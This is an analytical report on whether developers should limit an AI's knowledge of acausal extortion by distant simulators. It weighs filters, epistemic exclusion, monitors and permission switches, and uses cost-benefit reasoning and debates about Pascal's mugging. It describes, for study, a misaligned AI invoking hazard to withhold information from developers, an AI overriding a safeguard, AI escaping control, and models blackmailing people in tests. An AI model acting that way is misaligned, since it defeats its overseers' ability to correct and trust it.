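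Neutrality may be hard to maintain, because models that understand decision theory better have tended to favour EDT, and in the experiment on Kimi K2.6, playing games was enough to move the model towards CDT. Developers could detect such shifts by asking a model the same attitude questions before and after each round of training.

Competence also doesn't guarantee refusal, since even a perfect FDT agent gives in to some threats. Developers could train an AI to refuse every distant threat, which would commit them to a policy but not to a decision theory. Oesterheld and colleagues consider it unclear whether always refusing is reasonable, even for ordinary threats. The case for always refusing is stronger for distant threats, because the AI has no evidence of any particular threatener.

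### Postponing an inquiry

Developers could train an AI to recognise when it should put off learning something. In Nguyen's example, Alice and Bob insure each other against losing their money. Alice should make the agreement before checking her prospects, because she can still check later but can't forget what she has found out. Nguyen doubts that people with access to very capable AI would show this foresight by default.

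Before pursuing certain questions, an AI with this habit would consider whether the answer could spoil a bargain and whether the question could wait. For example, if its developers wanted to estimate how much of the universe their civilisation will eventually control, the AI could warn them that knowing this might weaken their bargaining position with distant agents, and let them decide whether to continue.

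Unlike with an epistemic exclusion, the AI would understand the reason for the habit and could explain it, so it would have less cause to suspect that an intruder had planted the habit. The habit would also cover conclusions that the AI could reach by itself, which a filter can't. But the AI would need to know a fair amount about acausal bargaining to recognise a risky question, so developers could not combine this training with a broad filter.

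Postponement works less well against threats, because an AI that recognises a threat has already thought of it. The AI could still stop before working out what the threatener wants or simulating the threatener in detail. A distant agent that foresaw this would have little reason to threaten the AI, since the AI would never learn the demand.

A misaligned AI might also use the habit as an excuse, calling a question hazardous to avoid telling its developers something they need to know, so the developers would have to be able to overrule it. They could test the habit by mixing risky questions with harmless ones that look similar, then counting how often the AI pursued the risky questions and how often it put off the harmless ones.

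### Adding good examples

In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding examples of AI behaving well reduced bad choices far more than filtering did. Tice and colleagues had language models write nearly 15 million documents about AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations. The documents included news reports, research papers and stories, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

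When the documents about good behaviour made up about 1 per cent of the training data, the rate of bad choices on questions drawn from articles fell from 45 to 9 per cent. Filtering alone reduced it to 31 per cent. The documents described situations like those in the article questions, which might have made these questions too easy. The researchers wrote no documents for the questions drawn from a textbook, and the rate on those fell from 40 to 6 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for filtering.

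The benefit lasted through the further training that turns a model into an assistant. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. Developers wouldn't have to start from scratch, because adding the documents only in the last tenth of the main training gave most of the improvement. However, models given good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

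Tice and colleagues also tried combining filtering with good examples. In most cases, filtering added a small benefit, which largely disappeared after the assistant training. They judged this too little to justify the complexity of filtering and the risk of discarding useful data. The team has said that it doesn't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI, partly because models would then understand AI much less well and be worse at helping with alignment research or advising policymakers. It is still open to removing particular items, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

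Their explanation for the difference is that many of the good examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. The filtered model had seen hardly any AI face such a choice, so it probably didn't know what was wrong with the harmful option. An AI that thinks of acausal extortion without knowing the replies to it is in a similar position. Developers could write documents in which an AI imagines a distant threatener, considers giving in, and then refuses or consults its developers. These documents would spread the idea of the threat, but always together with a reply.

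The effect may not carry over in full from such small models and simple tests. Good examples also gave no protection when the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, after which all of them behaved badly in other areas too. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether the benefits of such documents last. The benefits survived later reinforcement learning in one study, but in another they tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason, and the documents brought no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

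### Limiting what a belief can do

Developers could also accept that an AI may form strange beliefs about distant agents and limit what those beliefs can make it do. Arbital advises caution about any design in which the AI's beliefs about its surroundings could by themselves cause a catastrophe. It suggests a check that depends on something the AI senses directly.

Developers could allow an AI to start a large project only after it receives a signal from a particular switch. A distant agent could send the same signal to simulated copies of the AI, but it couldn't press the switch on Earth. The AI on Earth would therefore start no large project until a person pressed the switch, whoever it believed was behind the signal. The rule has to refer to the signal itself, because if the AI instead did whatever it thought the sender wanted, a change in its beliefs about the sender could still redirect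 it. The switch also wouldn't stop the AI from persuading someone to press it, or from doing harm through many small actions that needed no permission.

Arbital also describes hoped-for safeguards that would raise an alarm when an AI begins to imagine distant superintelligences planning to hack it. A separate system could monitor the AI's written reasoning for this. That system would need to know about the threat, but developers could limit it to raising the alarm.

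*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that separates belief from action more thoroughly. The predictor only estimates how likely statements are to be true, and its training never rewards it for what happens after people use its answers. Before training, developers would convert most texts into records of who wrote what. The predictor would then treat a written threat as evidence about its author, not as a fact or an instruction. Separate code would withhold any answer whose predicted risk of harm was too high.

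Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do equally well in training, before training has favoured any of them. The second is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training does not reward them.

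A distant agent would have nothing to threaten if a predictor had no stake in any outcome, so extortion in the strict sense should fail. This is an inference from the design, since the safety argument is about misalignment in the predictor itself. Simulators that influence the predictor's beliefs would still be a problem. Bengio and colleagues' example of a suitable prior favours models of the world with shorter descriptions, much as the Solomonoff prior favours shorter programs. If simulators could influence the Solomonoff prior, they might influence this one too.

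The proof wouldn't rule this out, because it measures danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from the same starting point and data. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave aside the possibility that someone engineered either of these to produce harmful results. Their argument also covers only the predictor. An agent that used the predictor to pursue its own goals could still receive threats against those goals.

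### Messages meant to protect people

Any measure that stops an AI from acting on simulation arguments, including a filter, would also weaken arguments that people have written to protect themselves. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, gives a misaligned AI about 40 reasons to spare humanity. Like Nelson and Matolcsi, he suggests that the AI may be in a simulation that tests how it treats people. He expects an AI trying to improve itself to read whatever humans have written about AI, and estimates that publishing his text raises humanity's chance of survival by about 1 per cent.

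Turchin asks the AI for very little. An AI that controlled a galaxy and spent a millionth of its resources on people would give them the energy of about 100,000 stars. Even if it thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that it was in a simulation, it would do better on average by sparing humanity, provided the simulator's reward was worth more than about a ten-thousandth of its resources, or 99 times the cost of sparing them. An AI that was too sceptical to give in to a large demand might therefore still agree to this one.

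One objection is that the argument relies on the same doubtful reasoning as acausal extortion, because the AI has to take a simulator seriously, guess what it wants and act accordingly. An AI that would do this for a kind simulator might also do it for a cruel one, and a millionth of a galaxy's resources could also create enormous suffering. Turchin considers two related objections. The first is that an AI might ignore such wagers, and he replies that the chance of being in a simulation may not be small. The second is that opposite wagers might cancel out, and he replies that killing everyone is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can change its mind later.

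The irreversibility argument gives an AI a reason for caution even if it is certain that its world is real. A narrow filter on acausal threats could leave that argument in the training data and remove only the simulation arguments. A misaligned AI could still look up the simulation arguments after escaping its developers' control, but Turchin wants it to read them before it has done anything irreversible.

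## Is the expected harm large enough to justify the cost?

Restricting what an AI knows may remove one risk and create another, so a developer has to compare the two. One way is to multiply each possible harm by its probability. Restriction is then worthwhile when

p × r × H > C + q × B.

On the left, p is the chance that an unrestricted early AI suffers or commits extortion with lasting effects, r is the share of that risk the restriction removes, and H is the size of the harm. On the right, C is the direct cost, such as staff time and lost knowledge, q is the chance that the restriction causes a lasting failure of its own, and B is the size of that failure. The restriction might cause such a failure by, for example, leaving the AI unable to recognise a bluff.

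### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.0001, r is 0.3, H and B are both 1,000,000 units, and C is 1 unit. The expected benefit of restriction is 0.0001 × 0.3 × 1,000,000, or 30 units. If q is 0.00001, the expected cost is 1 + 10, or 11 units, so the developer should restrict. Raising q to 0.00005 increases the expected cost to 1 + 50, or 51 units, which exceeds the benefit, so the developer shouldn't restrict. The expected benefit and cost are equal when q is 0.000029, or about 1 in 34,500.

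Larger stakes don't change the answer. If H and B were both a million times as large, the benefit would be 30 million units and the cost would be either about 10 million or about 50 million. When H and B are equal, dividing both sides by H gives

p × r > q + C ÷ H,

and the last term shrinks towards nothing as H grows. What remains is a comparison between p × r and q. Appeals to astronomical harm therefore show only that the direct cost hardly matters. With smaller stakes it can matter a great deal. At the lower value of q, restriction loses if H and B are below 50,000 units, because the direct cost then outweighs the net benefit.

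There is good reason to think H and B are similar in size. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats carried-out threats as a possible source of vast suffering, which would make H enormous. But a restricted AI that thought of the threat but not of the replies to it could hand over the same resources or bring about the same punishments. It might also miss large gains. According to the Manifund application by Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld, handling acausal interactions well could multiply the value humanity creates.

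H would be much larger than B if the restriction's only failures were missed trades and the developer considered extreme suffering far worse than a missed gain. If H were a hundred times B, the benefit in the example would be 3,000 units, and restriction would clearly be justified at either value of q. A defender of restriction who used this argument would have to show that ignorance couldn't itself lead to punishments.

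Nobody appears to have published an estimate of p, r or q for acausal extortion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026, includes questions on cybercrime losses, democratic backsliding and government restrictions on AI models, but none on acausal threats. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch takes the view that no powerful information hazard survives careful reasoning. This implies a very low p for an AI that reasons carefully, but he gives no number, and an early AI might not reason carefully.

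An estimate might not help much. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes this argument about forecasts of human extinction from AI, which far more people have studied. It compares that risk to alien invasion, which governments don't spend much time worrying about. In the worked example, a developer would have to distinguish a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 5 in 100,000 chance, and nobody knows how to do that for this kind of event.

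### Applying the test to the four restrictions

The next table keeps p at 0.0001 and H and B at 1,000,000. The values of r and C are again invented. The last column gives the highest q at which each restriction would still be worthwhile.

| Restriction | Share of risk removed (r) | Direct cost (C) | Highest acceptable q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer policy | 1% | 0.1 | 0.9 in a million |
| Narrow filter | 10% | 1 | 9 in a million |
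| Broad filter | 30% | 20 | 10 in a million |
| Epistemic exclusion | 50% | 20 | 30 in a million |

An answer policy would do little about an AI that reasons privately, but it removes no knowledge, and developers can withdraw it by changing an instruction. Its q may well be low enough to pass the test. Even then, the gain is less than 1 unit, and a developer would have better reasons to adopt the policy, such as sparing anxious users distress.

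A narrow filter probably has few direct drawbacks, since *Deep Ignorance* found little effect on unrelated knowledge even after removing about a tenth of the training data. The difficulty is q, because the filter also removes the forum threads in which people rebut the threats. In the earlier invented example, a filter lowered the AI's risk of giving in by 3 percentage points by making it less likely to think of the threat, but raised that risk by 13.5 points by hiding good replies. Both figures concern the same harm, so on these assumptions the filter increases expected harm however large the harm is. The filter would work better if developers could remove the threats and keep the replies, but a reply usually has to restate the threat.

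Yudkowsky argues for restriction on the grounds that an early AI has no known need to think about aliens, so it would lose almost nothing directly by not doing so. Even if he is right about aliens, a broad filter would also remove decision theory, which an AI needs to deal with its own copies and with anyone who can read its code. If Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld are right that poor reasoners are easier to exploit, q is also likely to be higher for a broad filter than for a narrow one. Yudkowsky's *distant SIs* doesn't discuss whether the restriction could itself cause a lasting failure.

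An epistemic exclusion would remove nearly all of the risk if it held, and the 50 per cent in the table is the chance that it would. If the AI removed the block, as *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* predicts, the exclusion could do harm as well as waste work, because the AI would have learned to distrust and override a safeguard. With a 50 per cent chance of removal, the exclusion would fail the test if more than about 1 in 17,000 removals led to lasting disaster.

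Even a restriction that passes the test isn't justified if another measure would do better. A surrogate goal of the kind Oesterheld and colleagues tested would lower H by making punishments harmless, leaving less for a restriction to prevent. Training an AI on good replies would lower p without hiding anything from it.

### Whether this is Pascal's mugging

In the worked example, p × r is 3 in 100,000, so restriction would almost certainly prevent nothing. A critic might compare a developer who restricts an AI's knowledge on this basis to the victim in Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment about tiny chances of enormous outcomes.

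Yudkowsky's original version, which LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* quotes, is a threat from a simulator. A stranger demands five dollars, or he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write out. Suppose he names a quadrillion people, and the victim thinks there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth. Her expected loss from refusing is 1,000 lives, so it seems she should pay. If she is more sceptical, he can name a larger number. In Bostrom's (2009) *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger offers a reward instead, and the victim values days of happy life without limit, so that 2,000 days are always twice as good as 1,000.

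An AI that calculated this way would give in to any distant agent it could imagine, if the imagined punishment were large enough. A developer who restricted the AI's knowledge only because H was vast would be making much the same calculation.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposes responding to the threat by committing in advance to ignore all blackmail and accept only trades that benefit both sides. It concedes that this doesn't help when the mugger promises a reward. An AI could adopt this policy, but the developer, whom nobody is threatening, would still have to decide how to protect an AI that might not keep to it.

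Another reply is that the probability may not be tiny. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* argues that people misapply the label to high-stakes cases where the probability isn't especially low. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* suggests that anyone who dismisses a risk above about 1 in 10,000 on these grounds should seriously reconsider. In the worked example, p is right at that threshold, but the chance that restriction makes a difference is less than a third of p. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, though, and the essay also objects to ignoring a problem just because one person is unlikely to affect it.

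Ignoring small probabilities also causes problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9 per cent chance of working, then for one worth a hundred years with a slightly lower chance, and so on. Each exchange looks sensible. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

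Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes has one of three unwelcome features. Under a reckless theory, it is right to give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a vast enough one. Under a timid theory, it is sometimes right to refuse an improvement, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third option is to reject the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same problem arises for harms. If expected value is the right guide, we can avoid recklessness about harms only by holding that there is a limit to how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such a limit, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

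A contributor to the discussion *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* thinks people might reasonably cap the value of rewards to themselves, but not when they are choosing on moral grounds. A developer deciding how to protect everyone else is choosing on moral grounds, so it would be hard to dismiss H by capping it.

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, offers a way to reject the mugger without ignoring every unlikely outcome. He compares the mugger, who promises to save a quadrillion people by magic, with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles in a week. Both outcomes are extremely unlikely, but snow in Los Angeles fits what people already believe about the world and magic doesn't. Kaczmarek calls an outcome outlandish if it could happen only in models of the world that a person scarcely believes, and he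 argues that a rational agent may ignore such outcomes.

It is unclear whether this rule lets a developer ignore distant simulators. A universe that extends far beyond what anyone can observe is a respectable idea in cosmology. But Kaczmarek suggests that being a brain in a vat is outlandish even if it breaks no law of nature, and being one of a million simulated copies is a similar possibility. Even if no simulators exist, though, an AI could wrongly believe in one and hand over resources to please it, and it isn't outlandish for a machine to have a false belief. A developer who accepted Kaczmarek's rule might therefore ignore much of the risk from real distant agents, but would still have to consider the risk that an AI was wrong about them.

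Opponents of restriction can also appeal to tiny chances of disaster. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), a mugger argues for a free pint using only plausible claims about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. One could make a similar argument about almost any change to an AI's training, including adding a filter.

A developer's rule for tiny probabilities has to apply to both sides of the inequality. If the developer ignores them all, p × r × H and q × B both drop out, leaving only the direct cost of restriction, so restriction isn't justified. If the developer counts them all, the answer again depends on whether p × r is larger than q. The same is true under a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, cited in an encyclopaedia article also titled *Pascal's mugging*. He proposes that the more people an agent's choice would supposedly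 affect, the less likely the agent is to be in a position to affect them. That would shrink both expected harms, by about the same factor if H and B are alike. The size of H can therefore justify restriction only if the developer counts that remote disaster and ignores the one on the other side.

### When nobody knows which way the effect goes

The comparison between p × r and q assumes that a developer can roughly estimate both. Suppose no one can say more than that p is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and q is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000. With the other figures unchanged, the net effect of restriction is between a loss of about 101 units and a gain of about 299.

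DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that it would be arbitrary to restrict on the basis of the middle of that range, a gain of about 99 units, because nothing in the evidence favours the middle over any other point. His argument concerns anyone who wants to do what is best for everyone, impartially considered. To prefer one act on impartial grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that it has better consequences overall. DiGiovanni argues that people have no such reason, because they understand the total consequences of their acts too vaguely and haven't thought of some of them at all. He concludes that impartial concern gives no grounds for preferring any act to any other.

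This problem probably applies to acausal extortion, because DiGiovanni lists possible interactions with other universes among the things people understand too poorly to judge by intuition. A developer has to either filter the data or leave it unfiltered, but DiGiovanni argues that being forced to choose isn't a reason for either option.

A common answer is that the unknown effects cancel out because they are as likely to be good as bad. DiGiovanni objects that not knowing whether the effects are good or bad overall isn't evidence that they balance. If it were, discovering one new consideration shouldn't upset the balance, yet it does. A developer might at first assume that a filter's unknown effects are neutral, then notice that the threats and the replies to them appear in the same discussions. That discovery counts against the filter, and it also affects what the developer should expect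 from considerations nobody has noticed yet.

DiGiovanni thinks rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide a person who is clueless about total consequences. These would count against filtering in secret if it misled users about what a model had learned. He also thinks it matters which part of the argument a critic rejects. A critic who sets aside the consequences nobody can judge should look at the visible effects, and the most visible effect of a filter is its cost. A critic who insists on best guesses has to include strange considerations as well as familiar ones, and can't leave out q because it is speculative. Others may accept most of the argument but still favour cautious steps, such as saving resources until the situation is clearer.

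*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* objects that it would be strange if even learning more didn't count as better than doing nothing. Learning seems to help in most subjects, and it isn't clear why impartial concern for others should be an exception. The piece acknowledges that new information can sometimes widen a range of estimates instead of narrowing it. If the objection is sound, a developer who can't judge whether a filter is worthwhile could still justify testing it.

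The grantmaker Thomas Larsen faced a similar question when he decided whether to fund Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld. He wrote on Manifund that acausal interactions are extremely difficult to think about, so the project was somewhat likely to achieve nothing. He also called the work "sign uncertain", meaning that even progress might do more harm than good.

Larsen funded the project anyway. He thought some people should be working on the subject, and everyone he trusted in the field had spoken well of this team, so he expected them to weigh the trade-offs carefully. Money was also scarce because Good Ventures, a large foundation that supports much AI safety work, doesn't fund this kind of project. About six months later, when fewer people had donated than he expected, he gave the project the rest of his grantmaking budget.

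Larsen's reasons support research better than they support restriction. He was relying on researchers to notice when an idea is harmful and drop it. A filter or an exclusion affects an AI directly, and continues to do so even if the developers were wrong about whether it helps or harms.

### Restricting first and deciding later

If a developer can't tell whether a restriction helps, it might seem safest to start with one. Teaching a model something later is much easier than making it forget, so the developer can still decide either way.

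Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.00001 or 0.00005. In the worked example, restriction then produces a net gain of 19 units or a net loss of 21, an average loss of 1 unit. Now suppose the gains and losses build up evenly over ten years, and the developers learn the correct value of q after one year. If the restriction is producing a net loss, they can lift it then, having lost 2.1 units. The average result becomes 0.5 × 19 − 0.5 × 2.1, a gain of 8.45 units, so the restriction is worthwhile on average if it can be reversed.

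The advantage disappears if all the harm happens in the first year, because lifting the restriction then comes too late and the average is again a loss of 1 unit. That could happen if an AI's early dispositions lock in. In their application, Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld say their work can't wait for future humans with AI assistance, partly because the decision theory that later AIs end up with may depend on the one that early AIs start with. Causal decision theory tends to preserve itself, so if developers filtered out the arguments against it and restored the texts later, the AI might no longer want to be persuaded.

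It is hard to judge how serious this danger is. The application's longer account of why the work is urgent is available only on request. The experiment on Kimi K2.6 suggests that developers who are still in control can change a model's attitudes with further training. Lock-in is more likely once AIs design their successors or shape what people believe about the subject.

Over several generations of models, the advantage of starting with a restriction is also smaller than it looks. A developer that leaves the texts in one model's training data can still filter them out of the next model's, provided it trains that model from scratch. But it can't undo anything the unrestricted model has already done, including what it has written on the public web.

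### Whether other problems should come first

Christiano accepts that people should think about strange ways AI could fail, but in his comments on Arbital he wrote that he didn't consider them "the place to focus for now". He sympathised with AI researchers who saw them as a distraction until the most pressing ordinary problems were solved.

C is higher under this argument, because the direct cost of a restriction includes whatever else the same people could have achieved. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that ordinary misalignment causes a harm of 1,000,000 units, and that a team could reduce that chance by a thousandth of its value. Its work would prevent 0.05 × 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 50, units of expected harm. If the team worked on restriction instead, C would be at least 50, and the costs of restriction in the worked example would outweigh its benefits even if q were zero.

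Raising this concern can also damage credibility. *Distant SIs* makes clear that the early critic on Arbital who wanted a higher standard of proof for strange-sounding concerns was also Christiano. Yudkowsky partly agreed in his reply, saying he wouldn't put this problem high on the list of things to explain to people who already had trouble taking AI risk seriously. He compared it to nanotechnology, which he also left out of his scenarios for such audiences, although he thought the physics was straightforward.

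Christiano's argument has become stronger in one respect since he made it. Language models have blackmailed people in tests, so researchers can now study ordinary coercion directly, while nobody has yet observed an AI seriously respond to a distant agent. But hardly anyone works on acausal interactions, so a few people may achieve more there than in a crowded field. Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld knew of no one else doing similar work even close to full-time.

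The measures also differ in how much they would take away from other work. A developer that already filters its data for weapons knowledge could extend the filter to acausal threats in a few days, so competing priorities are a weak objection to a narrow filter. They are a much stronger objection to an epistemic exclusion, which would take years of research because no method for it exists yet.
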